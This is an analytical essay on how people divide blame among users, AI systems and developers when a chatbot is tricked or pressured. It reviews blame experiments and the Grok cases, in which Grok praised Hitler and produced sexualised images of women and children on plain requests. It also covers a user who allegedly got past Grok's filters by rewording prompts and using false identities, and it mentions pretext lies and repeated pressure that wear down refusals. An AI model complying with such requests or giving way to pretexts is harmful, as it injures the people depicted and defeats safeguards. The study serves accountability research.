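The comparison between Studies 2 and 3 is limited because Carro and Lagnado recruited the participants for each study separately instead of randomly assigning people from one group to the different versions, and the participants in Study 3 were about seven years older on average. The story in Study 3 is also stranger, since the AI seeks money to launch its own political campaign and Henry obeys it for no stated reason. Some participants may have blamed him more because obeying such an AI seemed absurd.

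### Adding a developer

In Study 4, the AI has a developer who is at fault in both versions. When Henry orders the hack, the developer already knows from testing that the system can identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but releases it anyway to get ahead of competitors. When Henry asks only for money, the developer has failed to run adequate security tests, which experts say could have predicted the problem. Henry also goes grocery shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised, although the developer expects users to watch it.

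Participants gave the developer a rating of 77.8 for ignoring the test results and 82.2 for failing to test properly. The difference was not statistically significant, and Carro and Lagnado conclude that participants judged the developer similarly in both cases.

That conclusion goes further than the design allows, because Henry's request changes along with the developer's conduct. People might blame the developer more for knowingly releasing a dangerous system than for testing one poorly, but less when a criminal has ordered the crime. The two effects could cancel out. Separating them would have required combining each kind of developer with each kind of request.

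Still, participants blamed Henry only about ten points more than the developer, even though he openly ordered a crime. At least when a company has ignored a specific warning, people seem willing to blame it heavily along with the malicious user.

No version includes a developer that tested its system well and fixed what it found, so the study cannot show how much blame a company avoids by being careful. Such a developer would gain little public goodwill from its precautions if people still gave it a blame rating of 70, but a lot if they gave it 20. This matters for any argument that public blame encourages companies to invest in safeguards.

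### Does the developer take blame away from the user?

Carro and Lagnado report that introducing a negligent developer lowered participants' ratings of the user, Henry, but not of the AI. Henry's blame ratings were lower only when he asked for money, averaging 49.7 without the developer in Study 2 and 36.4 with it in Study 4. When he ordered the hack, the averages were 86.7 and 87.5.

Even the drop at medium agency is weak evidence, because its p-value of .044 was just under the usual .05 threshold and came from one of several follow-up tests. The AI's blame also fell, from 73.7 to 68.5, and the researchers did not find a statistically significant difference between its drop and Henry's. The data are therefore consistent with the developer reducing blame for both.

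The stories also differ in that Henry wanted the money for a political campaign in Study 2, a detail left out of Studies 1 and 4. His blame averaged 45.0 in Study 1 and was less than nine points lower in Study 4, a difference that could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. But in Study 4 he left the AI unsupervised, which was a new reason to blame him. Without that detail, the drop might have been larger.

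Adding the developer had a clearer effect on participants' answers about what would have happened without Henry. When Henry ordered the hack, they rated the likelihood that it would have happened without him at 24 out of 100 with no developer in the story and 59 with one. They may have reasoned that once a company releases a system that can attack banks, somebody will eventually use it that way. But they did not blame Henry less, which suggests that people do not excuse a deliberate wrongdoer just because someone else might have done the same.

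A developer could argue that the user is to blame for getting around its safeguards, and the user could reply that anyone might have done the same. If these results carry over to manipulation, people would reject the user's reply without necessarily accepting the developer's argument.

### Splitting the AI into two parts

Many current AI agents combine a large language model, which interprets the request and plans what to do, with software that lets it act. In Study 5, Carro and Lagnado described these as separate parties. The language model turned Henry's request into steps, and an "agentic tool" obtained users' credentials and transferred the money.

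When Henry ordered the hack, participants blamed the language model (48.1) and the tool (49.7) almost equally. Each received about as much blame as the whole AI had in Study 2. When Henry asked only for money, participants blamed the tool (79.3) more than the language model (69.9). The tool carried out the hack under the language model's direction, so people again gave more blame to the party closer to the harm when both parties were of the same kind.

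More surprisingly, describing the AI as two parts reduced Henry's blame for asking for money from 49.7 to 28.2. This drop is larger than the one associated with the developer, and 28.2 is also well below his 45.0 in Study 1. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility across the parts and so assigned less to the human.

The result casts doubt on their suggestion, based on Study 4, that a new human actor affects judgments only of other humans. Study 5 added no human or company, yet Henry's blame fell even more. People may blame an innocent user less whenever a story gives them more parties to consider or explains in more detail how the harm happened, so the developer's negligence may not have been what lowered Henry's blame.

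As in Study 4, none of this reduced the blame on a user who had ordered the crime. Henry received 92.9, his highest rating as a user in any of the studies. If the ratings were converted into shares, however, he would have about 49% of the total with the AI counted as two parties, compared with 65% with it counted as one. A company that wants to emphasise the user's fault would therefore do better to present its system as a single product, at least if the people judging the case divide a fixed total of blame.

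### Does it matter whether a human or a machine breaks the norm?

Carro and Lagnado's participants usually blamed a human more than an AI for the same conduct. *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) points to a different conclusion. Its three studies, with 628 participants in total, described harms to which a human and a machine had each contributed independently. The stories involved automated driving, medicine and military decisions, and none was about a user manipulating an AI.

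In the first two studies, participants blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that followed one, by about the same amount for humans and machines. In the third study, more blame for one agent went with less blame for the other, regardless of which was human, a pattern Meier and colleagues call compensatory. They conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans.

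The word "autonomous" may explain much of the disagreement. Neither agent in these studies was following the other's orders. In Carro and Lagnado's studies, the gap between blame for the AI and blame for a human was largest when the AI carried out an order to hack the bank, with the AI blamed about 40 points less. The gap was half as large when the AI chose the crime itself, and it might have been smaller still if people had seen that AI as fully independent of the user.

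Other experiments have had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study of shared driving in which people blamed the automated driver less when both it and the human made an error, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more across a range of difficult situations. The tasks differed, and people may expect different things from machines in each, which could explain the conflicting results.

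Carro and Lagnado found signs of the compensatory pattern when Henry asked for money, as he was blamed less once other parties entered the story. They found none when he ordered the hack. The faults of others do not seem to reduce blame for a party who deliberately causes harm, though they may for one who was merely careless.

If people assign blame for breaking norms, the effect of manipulation depends on which norm they apply to the AI. In the case of the man who lied to a chatbot to get into his former partner's email account, people who think an AI should help with requests that seem legitimate would blame only the user. Those who think an AI should never help someone get into an account without proof of their right to access it would also blame the AI. They might blame the developer too, because it decided what proof the AI should require.

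### No experiment has isolated trickery

Carro and Lagnado's three levels of agency describe who chose the goal and the means, but not what information the AI had when it acted. An AI that obeys an open order to hack a bank and one that helps because it was given a false story may both be following the user's plan, but only the first has been told that the plan is criminal.

The researchers acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a person who orders an AI to hack a bank might be red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, and that people might then judge the order differently. They did not vary this context. A manipulator could also falsely claim to be red-teaming, in the same words an honest tester would use.

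No published experiment seems to have compared a user who tricks or pressures an AI with one who openly asks it for the same harmful act. Nguyen and colleagues gave mock jurors four stories, in which a fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, a man passes on diet advice to a friend, an editor uploads a manuscript without permission, and a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website. None of these users deceives the AI. In the manuscript story, anonymous users later retrieve excerpts from the system, perhaps through clever prompting, but the jurors could not assign them any fault.

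The closest evidence about defeated safeguards comes from self-driving cars. In *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 163 people in the United Kingdom an animation of a car whose dashboard malfunctioned during a cyberattack. Beforehand, participants saw reviews that rated the car's readiness for such attacks at 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars out of five. Afterwards, they read that the company had responded either well or badly.

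The readiness rating had no statistically significant effect on how strongly participants agreed that the company was most to blame for the attack. The company's response did have a significant effect. Participants blamed the company more when it responded badly, even though its response came too late to have caused the attack. This resembles the culpable control model's claim that disliking a party can affect how people judge its earlier conduct, but people might also infer from a poor response that the company had been careless all along.

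This is only weak evidence that safeguards fail to protect a company from blame. The readiness rating was one of ten in the review, and participants ranked cybersecurity among the features they cared about least. The researchers also told all participants that the company had met the minimum legal requirements. Most importantly, an unnamed outsider attacked the car by unspecified means, so participants could not compare the company with a user who had lied to the system or pressed it repeatedly until it complied.

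*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied manipulation in the other direction, by chatbots. It asked people about dark patterns, designs that steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make. In a scenario where a chatbot simulated authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user, although some people in the study thought users should have been more sceptical. This does not show that participants would excuse a manipulated AI, because the company in this scenario was behind the manipulation, whereas a company whose chatbot is deceived is closer to being a target.

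A direct test could use the bank-hacking story and change only Henry's message. In one version he would openly order the hack, in another he would pretend to work for the bank's security team, and in a third he would repeat the order until the AI stopped refusing. Researchers could also vary whether the developer had seen the same tactic before and how it had responded.

Existing results support conflicting predictions for such a test. A convincing lie could lower the AI's blame below 47, because the AI would have less reason to foresee a crime. It could also raise the AI's blame if people think a system able to break into a bank should check who is asking. Repeated pressure might bring the AI more blame than a lie, since its earlier refusals would show that it could recognise the request as harmful. The developer's blame may depend less on how clever Henry's behaviour was than on whether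 the company had reason to expect it.

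## Experiments on manipulated people and when they are excused

Researchers have often studied how people judge a person who does wrong because someone else arranged it. Because there is no direct test on AI, these experiments are the best evidence on whether people accept manipulation as an excuse. In nearly all of them, one human manipulates another, usually by creating a need or a desire rather than by lying.

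### A famine and a raid

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw (2015) asked 78 people in the United States to read about industrial workers who raided a village during a food shortage, stole food and killed innocent people. The government had destroyed farm machinery and burned food stores, either to make the workers attack or by accident, depending on the version. The workers knew nothing of any plan, so they faced the same situation in both versions.

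Participants still blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid. Their average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 4.35, compared with 5.32 when the shortage was an accident. Their agreement that the government should be blamed was 6.27 when it had planned the raid and 5.05 when it had not.

A second study makes it less likely that the government simply took over some of the workers' blame. All 334 participants read that the government had planned a raid on a village called Shaki, but some read that the workers raided a different village, Nobi, instead. Blame for the workers averaged 3.89 when they raided Shaki and 4.27 when they raided Nobi. The difference is small, but blame for the government barely changed.

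Phillips and Shaw think a manipulator's intention changes how people see the causes of the act. If the government wanted the raid, people think it made the workers attack, and they see the workers less as the cause of their own conduct. In a later study with 405 people and four stories, the manipulator's intention lowered blame for the manipulated person by 0.73 points. Participants' answers about whether the manipulator "made" the person act accounted for 0.49 of those points, while their answers about how wrongly the manipulator had behaved accounted for almost none.

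A study with 300 people found no sign that participants imagined a harsher situation when someone had created it on purpose. They rated the situation an equally strong cause of the act either way.

The weak point of these analyses is that they depend on correlations. Participants may have decided to excuse the workers first, and then agreed that the government made them do it. Phillips and Shaw tested this reverse explanation in one study, and the results narrowly failed to support it.

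### Which parts of manipulation excuse

Manipulators do several things at once. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) tried to separate these things in seven experiments with 480 people each. In one of their six stories, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops something into a cup of coffee far below. A businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and a man called Cedric falls and dies.

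In the fully manipulative version, the tourist drops a pill that makes the businessman want to kill someone, and he kills Cedric deliberately. In the version without a manipulator, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric rather than be scalded.

Participants rated each party from 1 to 7 on moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation, and the researchers averaged the four ratings. The first experiment tested full manipulation, and the others tested one feature at a time. The table gives the average for the businessman, the second person in the chain. How much he intended varies from row to row, so only the two numbers in the same row can be compared.

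| Experiment | What the first party adds | Second person's responsibility without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full manipulation, instead of an accident involving no human | 5.74 | 3.52 |
| 2 | Being human | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| 3 | Acting on purpose | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| 4 | Foreseeing what the second person will do | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| 5 | Intending what the second person does | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| 6 | Intending the death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 |
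| 7 | Bypassing the second person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The features in experiments 2 to 4 had no statistically significant effect. People are not excused when a manipulator merely foresees what they will do. They are excused modestly when the manipulator intends the act or the death, and by far the most when the manipulation involves bypassing, as with the mind-altering pill. Only bypassing brought the rating of a person who meant to kill below the midpoint of the scale.

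Murray and Lombrozo explain this by how much the outcome depends on each person's wishes. Someone who intends an outcome will usually find another way if the first one fails, so if the tourist is set on killing Cedric, the death depends more on the tourist's wishes and less on the businessman's. Once a drug has given the businessman the desire to kill, his own wishes hardly matter.

When the businessman meant to kill, participants often held the tourist less responsible too, although the businessman could not have influenced what the tourist had already done. Manipulation may therefore explain only part of the drop in responsibility. People may hold anyone somewhat less responsible when somebody else wanted the same result.

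### People who know the truth or could refuse

The excuse also depends on what the manipulated person knew. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, told 240 people about Bill, who kills Mrs. White after thinking it over calmly. Half read that a scientist had taken Bill from an orphanage and raised him to want her dead, and 36% of this group agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will. The other half read that a different family had adopted Bill and that he came to hate her by chance, and 91% of them agreed.

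Philosophers disagree about why people like Bill seem unfree. Some think it is because their desires come from someone else, while others think it is because manipulation damages their ability to judge and choose. Sripada's results favour the second view. Participants tended to deny that Bill was free if they thought he had acted on false information or against who he was deep down. These beliefs statistically accounted for 82% of the difference between the two versions.

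Sripada then gave another 120 people the manipulation story with an extra paragraph in which Bill had learned right from wrong and knew the truth about Mrs. White. This time 66% agreed that he acted of his own free will, even though the scientist had shaped his desires as before.

The extra paragraph also tells readers that Bill is a person like anyone else and not a robot, which may have swayed them. Sripada also measured freedom and responsibility rather than blame. Bjornsson notes in *Outsourcing the Deep Self* that critics have called Sripada's earlier use of the same statistical technique flawed, but the rise from 36% to 66% doesn't depend on that technique.

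A person who knows what he is doing and could refuse has a much weaker excuse. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) told 90 people in the United Kingdom about Adam, who gives a hired attacker, Ben, an open instruction to attack a woman. She dies of her injuries. Participants rated Ben above Adam on 0-to-100 scales for cause (89.9 versus 75.0) and blame (91.0 versus 83.4), although Ben said he would not have attacked her without the instruction.

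Adam wanted Ben to attack, just as the government wanted the raid, so wanting someone else to act is not enough to make the person who acts look like the lesser cause. The study has no version in which Ben acts alone, so the instruction may still have reduced his blame somewhat. Nobody had restricted Ben's alternatives, whereas in an experiment that Murray and Lombrozo cite, people held a hostage who killed another hostage less responsible the more effectively the hijackers had restricted his alternatives.

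An instigator receives less blame when the result goes beyond what he wanted. In another of Cheung and colleagues' studies, with 136 people, Adam and Ben received almost equal blame when Adam had asked Ben to kill the victim. When Adam had asked Ben only to "rough up" the victim, Adam's blame averaged 85 and Ben's 94. A user who tricks an AI into a small harm and gets a large one might also receive slightly less blame, while the AI, like the workers who raided the wrong village, might receive more.

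### Carrying the excuse over to an AI

A user who lies to a chatbot intends what it does next. If Phillips and Shaw are right, people should think that the user made the chatbot do it, and blame the chatbot less. But people who see an AI as a mere tool already blame it little, so their blame can't fall much. In Murray and Lombrozo's first experiment, full manipulation lowered responsibility ratings by 2.2 points for humans but only about half a point for animals, objects and robots. Blame can probably fall further for current systems, since Carro and Lagnado's participants gave even an obedient AI a blame rating of about 47 out of 100.

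Most lies give the chatbot false information but don't bypass its reasoning. When the man in the email case claimed that the account belonged to his late mother, the chatbot still had to decide whether to help. Such lies are more like the tourist who changes the businessman's surroundings than the one who drugs him, which suggests that the chatbot has a modest excuse. Some other attacks are more like the drug, such as strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader but make the chatbot comply.

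However, a lie can hide what the act is, and the manipulators in these experiments mostly didn't hide it. The workers, the businessman and Bill all knew they were killing someone. A chatbot that accepts the story about the dead mother doesn't know it is doing harm. Sripada's participants were more willing to excuse Bill if they thought he had false information, so the chatbot's ignorance could make its excuse considerably stronger. People still wouldn't excuse it automatically, because they also blame humans for mistakes they should have avoided.

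An AI that gives in to repeated pressure has a weaker excuse than one that was lied to, because nobody deceived it. Its case is closer to Ben's than to Bill's, unless people think a chatbot has no real choice once a user presses hard enough.

### Has someone always manipulated an AI?

The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots cannot be morally responsible because engineers gave them their goals and values, which robots cannot discard. They call these goals and values "necessarily manipulated". If they are right, a user's lie cannot excuse an AI, because the AI was never blameworthy.

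Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, reply that whether manipulation excuses an agent depends on the kind of blame. Philosophers who argue that manipulation excuses people are usually asking whether those people deserve harmful treatment. Altehenger and colleagues defend a milder kind of blame, in which we judge an agent ruthless or selfish because of what its conduct expresses, and disapprove of it. For example, you can call someone cruel for stepping on your foot if she did it to hurt you, but not if somebody pushed her.

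Their main example is a self-driving taxi whose only goal on the road is profit. It runs over a man lying in the street because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. They argue that the taxi shows a lack of good will, since it would have stopped if it had wanted to avoid killing people. They add that it doesn't matter where its goals came from. A human driver who did the same would be ruthless even if a terrible childhood or evil neuroscientists had made him that way, though his history might make it unfair to punish him.

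Ordinary judgments give Hakli and Mäkelä only limited support. Most of Sripada's participants thought Bill was free once they knew he was well informed, even though someone else had designed his desires. Sripada also suspects that people do not see an agent as unfree when someone created all its desires from the start instead of overwriting earlier ones. An AI is closer to that case.

A developer that trained its chatbot to refuse did not want the harm, whereas the government in Phillips and Shaw's story wanted the raid. Many of Lima and colleagues' participants did reject blaming AI because humans programmed it. But Hakli and Mäkelä's claim is about what robots are fit to be blamed for, so no survey can refute it.

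One difficulty with the reply is that it requires AI systems to have desires. Altehenger and colleagues examine four theories of desire and conclude that three support this, while the fourth, which ties desires to feelings, leaves the question open. Another difficulty is that their taxi knows there is a man in the road, while a chatbot that believed a lie may be more like the person somebody pushed.

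Their view suggests asking whether such a chatbot would have acted differently if it had cared about the account's real owner. If it would have asked for proof, its failure to ask shows a lack of concern, and the lie is a poor excuse. The lie is a good excuse if it would have fooled even a caring and careful system.

The reply doesn't help the developer, though. Altehenger and colleagues argue that the missing desire explains the taxi's conduct partly because its designers could easily have given it that desire. This is also a reason to blame the designers.

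### The deceived AI and the outwitted developer

When people say that a user tricked an AI, they may be excusing the AI on the grounds that it acted on false information. They may also be excusing the developer, on the grounds that the user got past its precautions in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented. Companies make a version of this second excuse when they raise the misuse defence in court, as OpenAI did after a teenager killed himself and his parents sued the company.

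Cheung and colleagues describe a legal rule under which a later act can relieve an earlier party of responsibility for causing a harm if the act was free, deliberate and informed, and the earlier party could not reasonably have foreseen it. A deceived AI did not make an informed choice, so its act should not relieve the user who lied to it. The user's act was free, deliberate and informed, so whether it relieves the developer depends mainly on whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen it.

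Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz (2024), in *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, studied how people judge someone who failed to predict a bad outcome. People held the person responsible if he could easily have predicted it but did not care to find out, and were less likely to do so if the information was hard to get. If this applies to companies, not knowing about common pretexts would not excuse a developer that never tested its chatbot against them.

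People may also hold the developer somewhat less responsible simply because the user meant harm, whether or not he lied. In one version of Murray and Lombrozo's fifth experiment, the first party foresaw how the second person would react, but not the death. Participants rated the first party's responsibility at 4.45 on average when the second person merely foresaw the death and 3.86 when he intended it. This reduction is fairly small, and the developer might get the same reduction when a malicious user openly tells the system to do harm.

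The AI can have a good excuse when its developer has none. Suppose many users have already claimed to be settling a dead relative's affairs to get into other people's accounts. The same claim might still fool the chatbot, but the developer can no longer say it was surprised. If almost any story would fool the chatbot, its own excuse is stronger, but the developer's is weaker because the company released a system that was so easy to fool.

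When a user wears a chatbot down by asking repeatedly, deception doesn't excuse the chatbot, because the request was clear. But if the developer had tested thousands of long conversations and found that the chatbot almost always kept refusing, people might blame the company less than they would for failing to guard against a familiar lie.

A developer may also foresee a trick without being able to prevent it. Developers know that some users will lie about a death in the family, but a chatbot cannot easily check, and refusing everyone who mentions a death would turn away people who are really grieving. The developer could still have the chatbot explain how to ask the email provider for access to the relative's account, instead of how to get into it. A developer that had such an option and didn't use it can hardly claim that the user outwitted it.

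## Grok's sexualised images and the blame put on prompters

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on its social media platform X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said users had manipulated it. Six months later, Grok turned photos of women and children into sexualised images on request, and X announced that people who used it to make illegal images would face consequences. Most of the users who requested the sexualised images seem to have asked openly, without tricking Grok.

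### Two explanations of the July 2025 posts

On July 9, the day after the posts, Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and "too eager to please and be manipulated" (Axios, *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, 2025). PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that he later blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation, and a regression is a change that makes software worse, so even Musk's explanation included a mistake by xAI.

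There was little evidence of manipulation. PC Gamer traces the outburst to questions about recent floods in Texas, and especially to requests that Grok respond to posts that seemed to celebrate the deaths. Some of those users may have hoped for an offensive reply, but X invites people to ask Grok to comment on posts, so doing that hardly counts as manipulation.

By July 12, xAI had apologised and published a different explanation. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reported that xAI blamed a 16-hour update to code that fed into the bot. The update had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to the company's statement in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

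xAI also identified the lines in its own instructions that had caused the trouble, which Willison (2025) quotes. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The people who wrote the extremist posts were not necessarily talking to Grok, so many of them cannot have been manipulating it. Grok picked up their tone because xAI had told it to.

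Grok also generated an explanation in a post, quoted by PolitiFact, that called its earlier messages "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". This contradicts xAI's account that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

Microsoft apologised for Tay but still blamed a coordinated attack. xAI first blamed users, then its own instructions. Both explanations can be true, since a user can exploit a weakness that a company has created, but the first directs attention to the users and the second to the company. Someone who heard only Musk's first statement would not have known about the instructions.

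### What users asked for in the image case

xAI released an image generator, Grok Imagine, in 2025, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. On December 29 it added a feature that let people edit a photo with one click, according to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*. Users could also ask Grok on X to alter a photo that somebody else had posted. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, gives an example of a request that still worked on January 6: "put her in a transparent bikini." Grok posted the results publicly, where the woman in the photo could come across them.

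Users made these requests openly, without lying to Grok or having to keep asking. Grok had safeguards against nudity and sexually explicit images, as YouGov noted when it published a British survey on the subject, and users asked for bikinis and lingerie instead. Some may have been deliberately staying just inside the limits, but they were exploiting a gap in the safeguards rather than defeating them, because xAI had not tried to stop Grok from making such pictures.

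Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Interest rose sharply when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

Estimates of how many images were sexualised depend on the definition. Conger and colleagues had two AI models classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group that Musk sued in 2023 in a case later dismissed, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. That implies about three million sexualised images of men, women and children, but the group counted any image of a person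 in revealing clothing, such as swimwear.

The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone means the total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, looked at 20,000 images from the week to January 1 and found 30 of girls or very young women in bikinis or transparent clothes.

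None of these counts measures how many of the people pictured had consented, and some users, including Musk, made pictures of themselves. But even the lowest figures are far too high for a rare malfunction to explain.

The volume of requests also affects what the company could foresee, because X could see all of them while each user knew only about his own. Before the feature was released, xAI might have said that it expected some abuse but not this kind, a defence that helps a developer faced with an unusual trick. That defence gave it little protection after a day or two of near-identical requests, when it could predict the next day's images quite precisely.

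### X's answer and the case against it

When Chan's news agency asked xAI for comment, it received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies". X said it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible. It also repeated Musk's remark that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, takes Musk's statement to imply that Grok is a neutral tool and that its users bear all the responsibility. Musk's literal claim was only that X would punish the users, which is compatible with X also being at fault. But the comparison with uploading favours the company. Someone who uploads an illegal picture already has it, while many of Grok's users had only an ordinary photo, and Grok made the sexualised version and published it.

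Salvaggio argues that xAI influenced the outcome at every stage. It chose the training data and told Grok in the system prompt that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. AI companies can also rewrite a user's request before it reaches the image model, and check the image before anyone sees it. Grok already marked some images as not safe for work, so users had to click to view them. Salvaggio concludes that the company could detect such images and chose to publish them anyway.

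The last point is the strongest, although a detector good enough to put a warning on a picture may still be wrong too often to block pictures automatically. But mistakenly blocking a harmless beach photo does very little harm compared with publishing a sexualised image of a child, so a company could reasonably accept many such mistakes. The point about the system prompt is more speculative, because Salvaggio infers the effect of that line from its wording and did not test it.

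In a January 14 post quoted in Deepfake Watch, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. He said that Grok acted only on users' prompts and refused illegal requests. He also brought up manipulation again, saying that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" sometimes made it do something unexpected, and that xAI then fixed this as a bug.

Hacking of that sort would be manipulation and may explain some of the images, but it cannot explain why Grok complied with plain requests for a transparent bikini. Musk's denial was also about nudity, whereas most complaints were about images of people in underwear, swimwear or see-through clothes.

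### Later curbs and unfinished investigations

On January 8, X restricted Grok's image creation on the platform to people who paid for certain premium features, which considerably reduced the number of images. The following week, the company said Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

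These curbs count in X's favour, but they are also evidence that it had the capacity to prevent the harm, which is one of the Path Model's conditions for blame. X cut the number of images sharply within two weeks, so it could probably have introduced many of the same curbs before it released the feature.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes X's preparations. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. European law requires X to assess the risks of its services, but none of its three annual reports assessed Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a low risk. A company that uses the word "adversarial" expects people to try to get around its safeguards, so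 X can't easily claim to have been surprised when they did.

Several governments acted against both the users and the company. India ordered X to act against offending users and to review how it governed Grok. Malaysia's communications regulator investigated users who had broken the country's laws on obscene content and said it would summon a representative of X. Malaysia and Indonesia also blocked Grok. The Paris prosecutor's office extended an existing investigation of X to cover the images.

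Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on January 12, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Three days later it called X's new restrictions a "welcome development" but continued the investigation, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Britain's data protection regulator began its own inquiry.

Ofcom then decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its powers in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*. It can therefore judge the deployer, X, but not the developer, even though the two companies are affiliated. Digital Policy Alert records that on October 14 Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, and left it open. Ofcom has explained that it must issue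 a provisional decision and let X respond before it can penalise the company.

By December 3, 2026, eleven months after the images appeared, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had ruled on whether X was at fault. Vergnolle wrote that day that the outcome of the Commission's investigation of Grok would test whether Europe enforces its existing rules. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week.

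### xAI sues one of its users

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man, Terry Harwood, in a federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he broke its terms of service by using Grok to create child sexual abuse material. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026) describes the case as one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user for allegedly generating explicit material.

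In this case, unlike in January, the company alleges manipulation. According to Deepfake Watch, the company says Harwood opened accounts under false identities and kept rewording his prompts to get past Grok's filters. The company calls this a "calculated scheme to weaponize" its tool and stresses that Grok refused him repeatedly. If all of this is true, few people would doubt that he deserves severe blame.

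The refusals are evidence that xAI's safeguards worked some of the time, but they also mean that the company had a record of somebody repeatedly asking for abuse images of children and could have closed the account before he succeeded. False identities would have made this harder, since he could start again with a clean record. How much blame xAI deserves depends on how many refusals each account received and whether anyone at the company reviewed them, but a court can decide whether Harwood broke the terms of service without answering either question.

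xAI also cited its record of enforcement in 2026. It had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such cases, and these had led to at least 244 arrests. The numbers suggest that the company takes action against users. They also suggest that attempts to make such images are common, so xAI can hardly treat another attempt as unforeseeable.

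xAI is seeking unspecified damages and a permanent ban on Harwood's use of Grok, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI公司罕见起诉用户，马斯克xAI控告Grok使用者制作儿童不雅内容* (2026). The company says he harmed real victims and exposed xAI to legal risk and reputational damage. It thus presents itself as a victim of its user, much as many news stories presented Tay.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that other plaintiffs are suing xAI on the opposite theory. In a class action complaint amended a week before the Harwood suit, one plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abuse images from a single photo of her at age eleven. According to Deepfake Watch, she says xAI sent the national center only one report, attached only the original photo, and stopped responding when investigators asked for more. The plaintiffs also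 claim that xAI lacked "industry-standard guardrails".

Both lawsuits could succeed, because proof that a man broke xAI's rules on purpose would not show that xAI had built adequate safeguards.

### Polls on what AI companies should allow

While the images were spreading, YouGov surveyed people in Britain and the United States about what AI tools should be allowed to do. For the American survey, *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), it asked 1,133 adult citizens between January 8 and 10 whether "publicly available AI tools should or should not be allowed" to do each of fifteen things. YouGov's examples of "undressed" images were ones showing people in underwear, lingerie or bikinis without nudity, which is close to what many of Grok's users had been requesting.

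| AI tools generating | Britain: should not be allowed | Britain: should be allowed | US: should not be allowed | US: should be allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Undressed" images of children | 96% | 1% | 90% | 4% |
| "Undressed" images of adults | 87% | 5% | 80% | 9% |

Musk divides Americans politically, but their answers about adults differed little by party, with 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans opposed. The gap between women (86%) and men (73%) was larger. So the answers do not seem to have depended mainly on whether people liked Musk.

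On January 13, YouGov asked 5,357 British adults whether they would support or oppose making it illegal for AI companies to "supply tools designed to ..." (*Would you support or oppose making it illegal for AI companies to*, 2026). The answers split 64%, 11%, 5%, 12% and 8%. If they follow the usual order, from strong support to strong opposition with "don't know" at the end, 75% supported a ban and 17% opposed it. Because the question specified tools "designed" for this purpose, respondents may have been thinking of apps that only undress people, and xAI could say that it designed Grok for general use.

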